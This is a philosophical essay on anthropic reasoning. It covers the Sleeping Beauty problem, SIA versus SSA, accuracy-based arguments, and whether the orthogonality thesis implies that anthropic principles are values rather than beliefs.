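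Ackermans then applies this answer to the usual story, in which neither Elga nor Lewis ruled out that Beauty dreams. The dream happens on both days however the coin lands, so remembering it is no evidence about the coin, and two people with the same relevant evidence should have the same credence.

Terry Horgan made an older argument with a similar structure, but in his version Beauty was already awake and had to imagine what she would believe without knowing that she was awake. Joel Pust objected that she can't give "heads and Tuesday" any probability, even in imagination, because she is certain that she is conscious and she wouldn't be conscious on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. The dreamer avoids this objection because she is conscious on both days.

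*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) shows that Lewis's answer of 1/2 fails by his own standards, even if the dreamer has no precise view about what day it is. Suppose that her credence in heads is 1/2, as Lewis's reasoning implies, and that h is her credence that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. After she rules that case out, her credence in heads is (½ − h)/(1 − h). This is 1/3 if h is 1/4 and 4/9 if h is 1/10. It is below 1/2 for any h above zero, so a halfer only has to grant that the dreamer gives that case some credence.

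Double halfers can avoid this conclusion by rejecting ordinary updating and moving all of h to "heads and Monday". An example from Ackermans makes this look very implausible. Suppose you have lost track of the date in June and think all thirty days equally likely. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it landed heads, unless today is 1 June. You survive. Ordinary updating puts the probability of heads at 1/31. The double halfer's rule leaves it at 1/2 and assigns all of that to "heads and 1 June", which makes you about 52% confident that it is 1 June.

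The remaining option is to insist that a Beauty who dreams is in a different position from one who doesn't. SSA supports this if the reference class contains all her conscious moments. If each dream lasts as long as each interview, waking moments make up 1/3 of the class on heads and 1/2 on tails, so her credence in heads on waking is 2/5. If the dreams last ten times as long, her credence is 11/32, or about 0.34, and if she doesn't dream at all, it is 1/2. A follower of this kind of SSA updates in the ordinary way throughout, so Ackermans's argument doesn't show that she is inconsistent. But with dreams as long as the interviews, she has to say that a dreamer should be 4/7 confident that a fair coin landed heads, and that the length of Beauty's dreams is evidence about the coin.

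*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) uses a visitor, Prince Probability, to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. Before he enters the laboratory, he knows that the researchers will wake Beauty at least once, and his credence in heads is 1/2. If he is equally likely to come on either day, he finds her awake half the time on heads and always on tails, so his credence falls to 1/3 when he finds her awake. Halfers can accept this and keep Beauty's credence at 1/2, since he might have found her asleep and she could not have found herself asleep. But they then have to explain why Beauty and the prince should still disagree after telling each other everything they know.

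### Coins not yet tossed and people never created

Carlsmith argues for SIA mainly by showing what we would have to believe under SSA. Suppose you wake in a red jacket, and God tells you that you are the only person so far. He is about to toss a fair coin, and will create nobody else on heads but a million people in blue jackets on tails. If your reference class includes the people in blue, SSA makes you about a million to one confident of heads, because on tails you would probably have been one of them. Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads on Monday is a milder case of the same confidence about a fair coin.

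SSA's implications get stranger if you can choose what the creation of new people depends on. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you firmly resolve to create a trillion people unless the boulder swerves. A follower of SSA should expect it to swerve. Carlsmith considers this worse than the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence about cosmology. It is hard to disagree, because we know a good deal about how boulders move, but few of us have firm intuitions about how many observers the universe contains.

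SIA has a weaker version of this problem, as Carlsmith admits. Suppose you set up a machine that will put a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves, and then enter such a room yourself. Before you enter, SIA gives you no reason to expect a swerve or to think that your plan can cause one, which is why the problem is weaker. Once you are inside, SIA makes you almost certain that the boulder swerved. You could have predicted this change of mind, and also that you would probably come out to find that the boulder hadn't swerved. Carlsmith compares this to Beauty, whose credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 again on Wednesday. The comparison explains the shift, but the shift is still uncomfortable.

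Carlsmith adapts another pair of cases from Armstrong, in which some people are missing. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a coin. After an hour he kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails, and then rings a bell. You hear the bell, so you have survived. Your chance of wearing red was 1/10 at the start, and it is still 1/10 because people in either colour had an even chance of surviving. Your credence in heads is therefore also 1/10, since only the person in red survives on heads.

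Now suppose God creates only the survivors, one person in red on heads and nine in blue on tails. SIA again gives heads a probability of 1/10. SSA now gives 1/2, up from 1/10 in the first case, although the same people are alive in the same darkness. It is hard to see why it should matter whether the others died or never lived, and in 2009 Armstrong thought it didn't. According to Carlsmith, he later changed his view for reasons to do with decision theory, but those reasons don't answer the argument about evidence that the two cases raise.

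All these results depend on the reference class, and Carlsmith asks what could make one class the right one. Nothing SSA's defenders have said rules out that his own consists of himself, Winston Churchill, five distant aliens and the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe*. Bostrom answers that reasonable people can also differ over their prior probabilities, and that strong evidence still leads them to similar conclusions. Carlsmith grants that this comparison makes reference classes more respectable. But everyone needs priors, while only SSA also needs a reference class, a second subjective ingredient that nobody has explained how to interpret.

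### Is presumption avoidable?

None of this removes the standard objection to SIA, and Carlsmith agrees that the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence is a bad result. He offers several reasons for accepting SIA anyway. Nobody should be certain of SIA, so a sensible follower will be far less confident than the philosopher. If she gives SSA a credence of 10% and the physicists' experiments favour the smaller universe, she might end up with a credence of about 10% in the smaller universe, rather than one in a trillion. Imagining her losing bet after bet to the physicists is also a little unfair, because that almost never happens if SIA is correct. And a follower of SSA who knows her location is just as presumptuous in the opposite direction. If she knows that the Earth sits at the centre of either a small populated sphere or a vast one, she will be nearly certain that the sphere is small before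 anyone checks.

The most persuasive reason is that the philosopher's reasoning is ordinary thirding with larger numbers. If the researchers wake Beauty n times on tails, a thirder's credence in heads is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two wakings and about one in a trillion for a trillion wakings. Someone who accepts the small case and rejects the large one has to say at what number the reasoning stops working. Carlsmith therefore doubts that any better theory could both keep the answer of 1/3 and avoid presumption.

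A halfer can instead argue that the philosopher's conclusion is absurd, so thirding was wrong from the start. Whether to accept the conclusion or reject thirding depends on how good the independent case for thirding is. The dream argument reaches 1/3 by steps that have nothing to do with cosmology, and the same steps work for a trillion wakings. With that many days and a dream on each, a dreamer would think it very unlikely that the researchers were about to wake her if the coin had landed heads. Waking would then be overwhelming evidence for tails, so being confident of tails hardly seems presumptuous.

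Carlsmith mostly leaves betting out of this case, because bets depend on decision theory and altruism, and because people usually have to settle what they believe before they bet. They want to know whether the universe contains many copies of them, and they need to know this before they can decide what to do about it.

He also argues that people can follow a good policy without changing their beliefs to suit it. His example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take him to the city only if the driver expects him to pay on arrival, when he will have nothing to gain by paying. A hitchhiker who wants to be the sort of person who pays can do so without convincing himself that the driver will otherwise take him back to the desert. Likewise, if Beauty wants to bet as she would have planned to on Sunday, she can do so without changing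 her beliefs about the coin.

### How likely was I to exist?

The cases so far favour SIA, but they don't explain what SIA and SSA are disagreeing about. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a short derivation that does. To update on "I observe x", you need to know how probable it is in each world w that you would observe x. The derivation splits this into two questions, whether you exist in w and, if so, which observer you are:

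P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × Σᵢ P(I am observer i | I exist in w) × Oᵢ

Here Oᵢ is 1 if observer i observes x and 0 otherwise. If you are equally likely to be any of the N observers in w, and n of them observe x, the sum comes to n/N. The result is

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × n/N

and everything now depends on the first factor. If you were bound to exist in any world with suitable conditions, it is 1, and the formula is SSA with all observers in the reference class. If you were more likely to exist the more observers there were, it is proportional to N, which cancels the N below the line and leaves SIA. Someone who uses the minimal reference class gets off earlier, at the equal split. She thinks there was never any chance of her being a different observer, so it is no surprise that she has the evidence she has.

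Neither value of the first factor is easy to defend. To illustrate SIA, Carlsmith imagines God drawing people from a hat that contains everyone who might have existed. With M people in the hat and N draws, your chance of existing is N/M, and M cancels when you compare worlds. But if infinitely many people might have existed, your chance is zero for any finite number of draws. In the matching story for SSA, God first makes sure that you are in the world and then puts you into one of its bodies at random, which gives you an unearned privilege. Carlsmith finds neither story satisfying and argues from the verdicts instead. The essay finds SSA with all observers somewhat more compelling than SIA, so two writers who both treat this as a question of belief favor different answers.

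The dream argument avoids the question in Beauty's case. A dreamer knows that she exists, and she can ask how likely the researchers are to wake her today. The uncontroversial answer is 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. The argument doesn't carry over to the incubator, because on heads there is nobody in the second room to have the dream. In the 2024 paper, Ackermans allows that the equal split might fail for someone who is unsure who she is, even though it holds for someone who is unsure only what day it is. So a person could be a thirder about Beauty and have no firm view about the incubator, and the epistemic case for SIA as a general rule is weaker than the case for 1/3.

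However hard the question is, the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Suppose two people in the incubator have the same evidence, but only one cares about her possible copy. It would be odd if caring made her more likely to have existed in the tails world, so the essay objects to letting beliefs follow a person's ethics or decision theory.

The essay also questions why people who let decisions settle anthropic updating don't let them settle everything else. Paul Christiano, whose complaint about double counting the essay answers, accepts that principles such as simplicity can help to choose a prior, but he doesn't accept that any such principle can support updating. The essay finds no reason for this difference. It adds that someone who made only one decision in her life could never be exploited by a series of bets or rely on long-run averages, but she would presumably still expect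 some things more than others.

A pragmatist could reply that simple priors are also justified by the good decisions they lead to. That is consistent, but it is then a view about all belief rather than about SIA and SSA in particular. The independence argument shows only that if Beauty has a correct credence, her values don't determine it. It doesn't show that she has one, which Armstrong doubted in his sceptical period.

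### Counting frequencies and errors

Armstrong's doubt is about what "I" refers to. Saying that an event has a probability of 10% roughly means that I would expect to see events like it about a tenth of the time. If there are several copies of me, it isn't clear whose experience this describes. In 1,000 runs of Beauty's experiment, heads accounts for about 500 of the 1,500 wakings and 500 of the 1,000 runs, and more runs won't make the two frequencies converge. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that other writers have also called the problem ill-posed or indeterminate.

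The same ambiguity arises in cases without copies. An insurer estimating the chance that a sixty-year-old smoker will die this year gets one figure from the records of smokers and another from the records of sixty-year-olds. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group with good records, here sixty-year-olds who smoke. Beauty's present waking is narrower than the run it belongs to, which seems to favour counting by wakings. Halfers will object that this assumes her waking is a random draw from all the wakings in the series, which they deny.

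We could also look for a correct credence by asking which one would be most accurate. In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, Kierland and Monton (2003) measure inaccuracy by squared error, which Briggs later also used to pair each credence with a decision theory. The table shows the results over 1,000 runs.

| Beauty's credence in heads | Errors added over all wakings | Average error in each run, added over runs |
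|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 333 | 278 |
| 1/2 | 375 | 250 |

The thirder has the smaller total inaccuracy and the halfer has the smaller average. According to *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom*, Kierland and Monton found that the rational credence depends on which of these Beauty wants to minimise. The paper itself argues that halfing does badly even on average accuracy, because another credence dominates it and none dominates thirding. That argument must compare credences differently from the table, since no credence has a smaller average inaccuracy than 1/2 when the expectation is taken on Sunday.

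The word "average" is ambiguous. The forum post *Sleeping Beauty*, which takes an accuracy-based approach, considers a series of experiments and distinguishes adding up every error from adding up each run's mean error. One could also average the errors over all 1,500 wakings, which favours the thirder, whose average error is then 0.222, compared with 0.25 for the halfer.

Caring only about the accuracy of her present belief, and not about her other wakings or other runs, doesn't help Beauty choose a credence either. When accuracy is measured by squared error, you expect whatever credence you already hold to be the most accurate. A thirder who considers only her present belief will therefore conclude that 1/3 is best, and a halfer will conclude that 1/2 is. Beauty needs a credence before she can work out which one to expect to be most accurate, just as the egoist with the coupon needed to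 know the odds before she could work out her price.

### Is the choice between sum and average a value judgement?

If accuracy is simply something Beauty wants more of, then whether making the same mistake twice is twice as bad as making it once looks like a question about value. It resembles the question of whether to add or average people's gains. Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion, since different ways of dividing the penalty for errors among copies produce SIA's probabilities or SSA's.

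But adding up errors and averaging them both give the wrong answer in some cases where we already know the right credence. Suppose a newspaper will print a forecaster's probability for heads once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She can minimise the total error in print by submitting 1/3, but she should still believe 1/2. Averaging fails in Carlsmith's case, where one person out of ten gets a red jacket on heads and all ten do on tails. If we average the errors of the people in red within each world, the best credence in heads is 1/2. But finding that your own jacket is red is evidence for tails, and should lower your credence in heads to 1/11.

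In each case we reject the method because it conflicts with the evidence, without first asking what the forecaster or the person in red cares about. This suggests that neither adding nor averaging explains why a credence is right. To know which method suits Beauty, we would already have to know what evidence being awake gives her about the coin. Someone who chooses the total because she dislikes repeated mistakes has made a value judgement about how to manage her errors, which doesn't settle what her evidence supports.

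Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, separates these two questions more carefully. An ideal agent never loses information, so Beauty can't be ideal, because her Tuesday state will be a copy of her Monday state. Schwarz asks which beliefs she should be disposed to form on waking if she wants them to be as accurate as possible, judged from Sunday. If only the next morning counted, the best beliefs would be a credence of 1/2 in heads and certainty that it is Monday. But on tails she would then wake on Tuesday wrongly certain that it is Monday. So Schwarz counts her Monday and Tuesday beliefs equally, which leaves her unsure of the day and keeps her credence in heads at 1/2.

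Yet Schwarz agrees with thirders that the evidence Beauty has on waking supports 1/3. On this account, the best policy for someone who will lose information differs from believing what her evidence supports when she wakes. Thirders and halfers could then both be right, about different things, and neither would have to mention money or copies. Ackermans, in the 2026 paper, replies that the policy of maximising average expected accuracy has very counterintuitive consequences elsewhere, and that even an improved version no longer supports 1/2. If Schwarz is right, though, the thirder has the better answer to Beauty's question about the cup, because that question is about what her evidence shows.

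### What a person could remember

One reply to Armstrong is that people may be able to test SIA against SSA. Copying is physically possible, so tiny events that split or duplicate observers might be happening all the time. If so, the frequencies of these events have already affected what each of us remembers, and a clever enough person could use her memories to choose between SIA and SSA. This would settle the question only for her and for those who share enough of her memories, but observations support the theory of gravity in the same limited way.

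Suppose a thousand people each toss their own coin every day. A machine copies anyone whose coin lands tails, and each copy has all the original's memories and a copy of her diary. After the first day, about 500 people remember heads and 1,000 remember tails. After a hundred days, most diaries will record tails about two-thirds of the time. A person who reads this in her own diary has an ordinary inductive reason, independent of her values, to be about 2/3 confident of tails the next time she wakes from the machine. SIA gives that answer, and so does SSA with everyone in the reference class, because one person's coin hardly changes the total number of people. SSA with the minimal reference class gives 1/2, so the diaries are evidence against it.

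The check gives a different result if one coin decides for everybody. On tails the machine copies the whole population, so everyone alive has the same diary. Before opening it after a hundred days, a follower of SIA expects about 67 tails, since histories with more tails contain more people. A follower of SSA whose reference class is everyone now alive expects about 50, which is what almost any actual series of a hundred tosses would contain. The follower of SIA can correctly reply that the rare histories with far more tails contain most of the people who might have read such a diary. But she can't point to any of them, and someone who had opened diary after diary and always found about half tails would have good reason to stop expecting more than half.

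Memory could therefore give a person evidence about which rule predicts well in a world like hers, and in this last case the evidence would favour SSA. Beauty can't get such evidence from memory, because the drug erases her record of each waking. Even if the researchers kept a diary for her, they would have to decide whether to write one line per waking or one per run.

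## Could equally intelligent agents differ over SIA and SSA as they differ over goals?

If no diary could settle the matter, two equally intelligent people might know everything about Beauty's experiment and still disagree forever about the coin. Their disagreement could then seem less like a factual dispute and more like a difference in goals, such as that between a stamp collector and a birdwatcher. A short exchange on an online forum developed this idea into a thesis about values.

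The exchange began when someone asked whether a solution to the problem of logical counterfactuals would also solve anthropic problems. A logical counterfactual concerns what would follow if a fixed procedure, such as an agent's decision procedure, gave a different answer than it actually does. Beauty uses the same procedure at both wakings, so she could use a good theory of logical counterfactuals to work out which of her choices are linked. The questioner suspected that little else would remain to be solved. Once Beauty can count the linked bets, she can work out which ones to accept, and she can turn any other question about her situation into a question about a bet.

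One participant disagreed. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether someone makes an identical copy of me tomorrow. Even if I can coordinate perfectly with the copy, that doesn't help me decide how to value its wellbeing. The questioner thought this sounded much like the view that *Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) defends, but preferred to keep values and decision theory separate. An agent's utility function covers both her own experiences and the state of everything else, including other people. How much she cares about her copies is then an input to a decision theory, which doesn't have to justify it.

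On one view, the choice of anthropic principle belongs to axiology, meaning whatever an agent happens to value, so the orthogonality thesis applies to it. Equally intelligent agents can follow different anthropic principles, just as they can maximise different things. A decision theory should be able to work with most of these principles, but it can't choose between SIA and SSA.

The participants agreed that their disagreement seemed to be about definitions. The questioner then asked whether logical counterfactuals would solve anthropics as the questioner defined it, and the only reply was that the definition was unclear. A definition can settle whether "anthropics" includes the value of copies, but not whether a thirder or a halfer could be mistaken about the coin.

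### What the orthogonality thesis covers

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By a final goal he means something an agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition is relevant to SIA and SSA because they are rules for forming credences, which agents use to make predictions.

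Bostrom grants that a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and that an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, which leaves open how hard it would be to build an agent with a particular goal.

*General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong's defence of the thesis, goes further and calls it false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to prove a mathematical statement chosen because a more intelligent version of oneself couldn't prove it. Others are too complicated to use, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. For agents that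 humans could build, he argues only that high intelligence constrains their final goals extremely little.

Armstrong excludes goals about intelligence because an agent's intelligence can't vary freely while such a goal stays fixed. Anthropic principles could raise the same problem. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes skill at prediction, so if SIA makes an agent better or worse at prediction than SSA does, the choice between them affects how intelligent the agent is.

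### The argument for the thesis

Nobody in the forum exchange set out a full argument, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. An anthropic principle matters only through the weight it gives to outcomes for an agent's copies.
2. Neither the facts nor the requirements of rationality fix that weight.
3. A weight that they don't fix is one of the agent's values.
4. Intelligence is compatible with almost any values.

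Equally intelligent agents may therefore follow different anthropic principles, and none of them is mistaken.

The orthogonality thesis, the last premise, supports only the first half of this conclusion, that one brilliant agent could use SIA and another SSA. The second half, that neither is mistaken, has to come from the premises about what fixes the weight, and those would be just as controversial without the thesis.

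### Does a principle only weigh outcomes?

People who doubt that anthropic principles do more than guide choices sometimes argue that nothing constrains a belief that has no effect on action. In another forum discussion, someone made this point by demanding that beliefs make a difference to decisions.

A commenter elsewhere on the forum gave an example that involves no copies. Alice guesses how a fair coin landed. If she correctly guesses heads, she gets $100. If she correctly guesses tails, two strangers get $100 each. A selfish Alice should guess heads and an impartial one should guess tails. The commenter argued that because ordinary decisions depend on values, we should expect anthropic decisions to depend on them too. That seems right, but both versions of Alice are 50% confident of heads, so the example also shows that a person's values can determine her guess without determining her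 credence.

Anthropic reasoning can also be useful to people who have no copies to care about. Suppose a historian wants to know how close the world came to nuclear war in the last century, and wonders whether her own survival biases the evidence. She can't change what happened in 1962, but as one forum participant said of this case, being right gives you a better model of the world. She might use that model to decide how much to worry about the next crisis. Her decision would depend on how dangerous such crises are, and she needn't give any weight to the welfare of copies.

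In a simpler case, a factory makes 1,000 paperclips if Beauty's coin lands tails and none if it lands heads. When she wakes, her estimate of the expected number of paperclips is about 667 if she uses SIA and 500 if she uses SSA. Her estimate doesn't depend on whether she likes paperclips or cares about her other waking.

This complicates applying the orthogonality thesis to SIA. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article, explains that a paperclip maximiser can reason well because questions such as "How many paperclips would result from this policy?" are purely factual, and it can answer them without considering whether paperclips are good. On this view, agents with different goals can agree on all factual questions and differ only in how they rank the outcomes. But Beauty used SIA or SSA to answer a factual question about paperclips, so anyone who calls the principle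 a value has to explain why it affects the answer.

A defender could say that a sensible paperclip maximiser would choose a policy on Sunday, when thirders and halfers agree about the coin. That would work, but an agent that decides this way doesn't use an anthropic principle, so it doesn't have one among its values.

### Does anything fix the weight?

If the dream argument for thirding succeeds, Beauty's evidence determines her credence, and the second premise of the argument for the thesis is false. Credences aside, it is easier to believe that nothing forces everyone to agree on how much an agent should care about outcomes for her copies.

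*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes an organisation choosing between two options, one of which risks shutting down every copy of you. The organisation, which follows a version of utilitarianism, is indifferent between them, but the author isn't. The author's intuition is that extra identical copies add little value, and that losing some of them matters little as long as one survives.

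To see what this intuition implies, suppose the organisation can either keep 50 of your 100 copies for certain or toss a coin to keep all or none. If every copy counts equally, each option is worth 50 copies on average. But if the first copy is worth 1 and each further copy adds only 0.01, keeping 50 is worth 1.49, while the coin toss is worth ½ × 1.99, or about 1. Someone who values copies this way will keep the 50, and she doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything.

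However, facts could correct some of these attitudes. Suppose someone is about to copy the brain of a person in severe pain. The pain is a strong reason not to make the copy if doing so would create a second experience of pain, but no reason if it wouldn't. A person who thinks the copying is harmless because "it's all one experience" may be wrong about how many experiences there will be, even if she describes her view as a preference.

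Even if we agree that two people will be in pain, we can still ask how to combine their pains with everyone else's. If there is a true theory of the good, this question has a true answer too. The second premise therefore requires scepticism about ethics as well as about Beauty's credence. Many people are sceptical about both, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't support either kind of scepticism.

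### Is everything unsettled a value?

Even if nothing fixes the weight, it might not be a value. *The Unexpected Clanging* describes a case in which no credence can be right, though nobody would call the choice between credences a matter of taste. One of two boxes contains a toy monkey that will clang its cymbal in an hour, and you have to estimate the probability that it is in the first box. A predictor called Omega has simulated your thinking and used your final estimate, p, to set the true probability, which is p/2 unless p is zero, in which case it is 1.

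| Your final estimate | True probability | Your error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whatever estimate you settle on, you know immediately that it is wrong. The post concludes that you have to accept this, since a powerful enough predictor can always put you in this position. But 0.01 is clearly a better estimate than 0.9, whatever you care about. So even if Beauty's evidence doesn't single out one credence, it doesn't follow that she can choose any credence she likes. A defender of the thesis would have to show that nothing makes either 1/3 or 1/2 better than the other.

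People also settle some open questions by convention. Nothing about the Earth requires maps to put north at the top, and a navigator who draws them that way needn't care about north. Beauty could likewise adopt SIA as a convenient way to keep track of her bets, and switch to SSA if someone showed her that it made the sums easier.

The premise may also make too many things count as values. Two people can know every fact about Newcomb's problem and still disagree about whether to take one box or two, and neither will accept the other's standard of rational choice. If such a dispute is a difference in values, then CDT and EDT are values too. The forum thesis was that SIA and SSA belong to axiology and not to decision theory, but this contrast disappears if decision theory also belongs to axiology. Prior probabilities would become values for the same reason, which is already consistent with Wei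 Dai's view of probability as caring.

One test of whether something works as a final goal is whether the agent would protect it. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, but that it will readily change its other aims when it learns something new. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that more people would die if he took it.

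Suppose a Beauty who follows EDT and SIA wants as many paperclips as possible. She knows on Sunday that this combination will make her overpay for coupons during the week. She refuses a pill that would make her want staples instead, because taking it would mean fewer paperclips. But she takes a pill that would make her a halfer for the week, because it would save money that she can spend on paperclips. She treats SIA as a tool and gives it up when it interferes with her goal.

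By contrast, a total utilitarian would refuse a pill that made her care about the average, because she would expect to make worse choices, by her present standards, whenever the total and the average conflict. So the way she combines people's welfare works as a final goal. An agent could also be devoted to SIA for its own sake and refuse ever to become a halfer, but that wouldn't make SIA a value, any more than people's devotion to astrology makes astrology one.

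### Possible agents and mistaken agents

Intelligent followers of both principles could probably exist. *General purpose intelligence* points out that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to make a strong claim. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then a society that badly wanted to build one would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. We can apply the same test to SSA. It is hard to believe that such a society couldn't build a highly capable agent that uses SSA, especially if the agent spends its life on tasks where SSA and SIA give the same answers.

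But the society could also build a highly capable agent with an unshakeable belief that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. This belief would rarely affect the agent's actions, and it would have about a 50% chance of being false. So a belief can be open to criticism even if the test shows that a capable agent could hold it.

A similar limit applies to one of the usual arguments for orthogonality, that the space of possible minds is so large that it probably contains minds with almost any goal. Arbital acknowledges that this argument is very generic and could apply to any property of a mind. The same space presumably contains minds that use SIA, minds that use SSA, and minds that consistently make the same multiplication mistake.

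The article also says that the thesis is descriptive and doesn't imply moral relativism. If we watch a paperclip maximiser turn a person into paperclips, we learn that this makes more paperclips, but not that paperclips are as good as people, because the maximiser never considered that question. Similarly, if we watch an intelligent agent bet as a halfer, we don't learn that halfing is as well supported as thirding.

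Bostrom discusses an example from Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that the man needn't be unintelligent, since he might be excellent at planning and prediction.

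Suppose an arbitrarily intelligent agent uses SIA when the coin is silver and SSA when it is copper. She can give no reason for this and doesn't think she needs one. If the choice between anthropic principles were only a matter of taste, this would be fine. Most thirders and halfers would say it isn't, because the coin's metal has nothing to do with what Beauty learns on waking. The orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent, but, as with Parfit's man, it leaves open whether she is irrational.

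Arbital supports a stronger version of the thesis with another thought experiment. If aliens offered you a fortune for every paperclip, you would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, so an agent that simply wants paperclips should have none either. The same reasoning works for betting on Beauty's coin. A halfer whom aliens paid to bet like a thirder could start at once, but if they paid her to *expect* tails, she would find this as hard as expecting rain for money. The thought experiment suggests that an intelligent agent could easily adopt either style of betting, but it gives less support to the idea that the agent could choose either credence.

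### How rejecting induction differs from having another goal

Induction is the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Since Hume, philosophers have known that it is hard to justify induction without assuming it. A counter-inductivist, who expects the future to differ from the past, can defend her method in its own terms by saying that it has always failed before and so should work next time. Nobody can convince her that she is wrong using only the facts she accepts and her own standards of reasoning. If a view counted as a value whenever its holder could not be convinced in this way, rejecting induction would be a value too.

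But rejecting induction is very different from having an unusual goal. A paperclip maximiser can plan as well as anyone else. A counter-inductivist who wants paperclips expects her factory's machines to stop working because they have always worked before. Unless past patterns suddenly stop holding, she won't make many paperclips. She does badly at prediction and planning, so by Bostrom's definition she isn't very intelligent.

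For unusual values to make up for the counter-inductivist's predictions, her values would have to change every morning. After n sunrises in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the sun will rise again. After 99 sunrises, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of another. Suppose the counter-inductivist reverses them, to 100 to 1 against. To make the same bets as everyone else, she must care 10,000 times as much about what happens if the sun rises as about what happens if it doesn't. After another sunrise the figure is 10,201, and it grows with each sunrise after that.

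The adjustment is much smaller for SIA and SSA than for induction. A causal halfer who cares twice as much about each pound on tails will pay the same for a coupon as a causal thirder who values every pound equally. That factor of two stays the same however many times the researchers repeat the experiment. This makes SIA easier to mistake for a value than induction, but the size of the adjustment doesn't determine whether something is a value.

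In other cases, the choice of principle visibly affects an agent's success. Carlsmith's follower of SSA firmly resolves to create a trillion people unless a boulder swerves away from a puppy, and then expects it to swerve. If she could have picked up the puppy instead, her plan is poor. An outsider watching many such rescues would see the boulders roll on as usual. She wants to save the puppy as much as anyone does, so her failure can't come from a difference in goals, and it looks much more like the counter-inductivist's trouble with her factory.

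Disagreement over SIA and SSA therefore falls somewhere between disagreement over goals and disagreement over induction. In Beauty's case, unlike the counter-inductivist's, there is no record of failures that both sides would accept. But in cases like the boulder, following a principle can make an agent worse at getting what she wants, which a final goal doesn't do in the same way.

### Agents that don't care about copies

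The participant who linked anthropics to orthogonality didn't fully accept the thesis either. This person found it unnatural to build values around instances of agents, because they saw worlds, and agents' maps of them, as more basic than agents. They questioned the emphasis on anthropics, and perhaps even on agents, rather than whether anthropic principles are a matter of values. The questioner agreed that such values seem unnatural, but preferred to talk about particular instances of agents instead of maps and worlds.

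This reservation limits the thesis, at best, to agents who care about their copies for the copies' own sake. A paperclip maximiser, the standard illustration of orthogonality, ranks worlds by the number of paperclips in them and cares how its copies fare only insofar as they make paperclips. If SIA and SSA were ways of valuing outcomes for one's copies, it would have no use for either. Yet when it wakes in Beauty's position and wonders how many paperclips the factory has made, it seems to need one of them, or some other way to reach an answer.

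### Choices that would have prevented your existence

The questioner also didn't want to exclude values from anthropics completely. In some problems, you find that if you had chosen differently, you would never have existed, and it isn't clear how to value that outcome or even whom "you" refers to. The questioner's example was the Evil Genie puzzle, which *The Unexpected Clanging* describes as one in which you immediately regret whichever decision you make.

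A simpler case shows why such problems are difficult. A predictor that is never wrong creates you only if it foresees that you will hand over £10. You wake up with the money in your hand. Your life is worth £50 to you if you keep the money and £40 if you pay. If you were the sort of person who kept the £10, the predictor would not have created you, even though keeping it is tempting once you exist.

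To compare the two policies, you need a value for never having existed. If you set it at zero, paying is better, because £40 is more than nothing. But if your life were worth only £5 before the payment, paying would leave you £5 worse off than never existing, so you would prefer to be someone who keeps the money. If you think nobody can be better or worse off than if they had never lived, you can't compare the policies.

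Your values matter here, but they don't give you a reason to prefer SIA or SSA. Both principles give zero weight to a world that contains nobody with your evidence, so under either one you can rule out being in the empty world. Under either one, keeping the money would also be better if your existence were already settled. Someone who pays does so because she cares about which policy she has, or about a world that her evidence rules out. The case is evidence that some anthropic problems involve values, but it doesn't show that the choice between SIA and SSA does.

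### How far the comparison with goals holds

Changing a capable agent's goal from paperclips to stamps needn't make it worse at planning. The effect of changing its anthropic principle depends on its decision theory. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer with the same goal do equally well with Beauty's coupons, so as far as these bets go, they are equally intelligent in Bostrom's sense. But if the evidential halfer becomes a thirder but keeps her decision theory, and she decides afresh at each waking, she does worse.

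The effect is larger if Beauty wakes a thousand times on tails. As an evidential thirder, she will pay £0.9999 for a coupon that pays £1 on tails. She loses almost £1 on heads and gains a total of only 10p on tails, so she loses about 45p on average. An evidential halfer with the same goal refuses the coupon and so does better on average.

The evidential thirder could again reply that her later choices need not be the ones that looked best on Sunday. But she would then be defending those choices as correct given what she believes about the coin, which is odd if she thinks SIA is only one of her values.

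Highly intelligent agents could still follow different anthropic principles and be equally good at achieving their goals, if their decision theories make up for the difference or they rarely meet a case where it matters. Agents who care about their copies could also have different goals, with some adding up the copies' gains and others averaging them. Neither possibility rules out Beauty being wrong about how likely the coin is to have landed heads.
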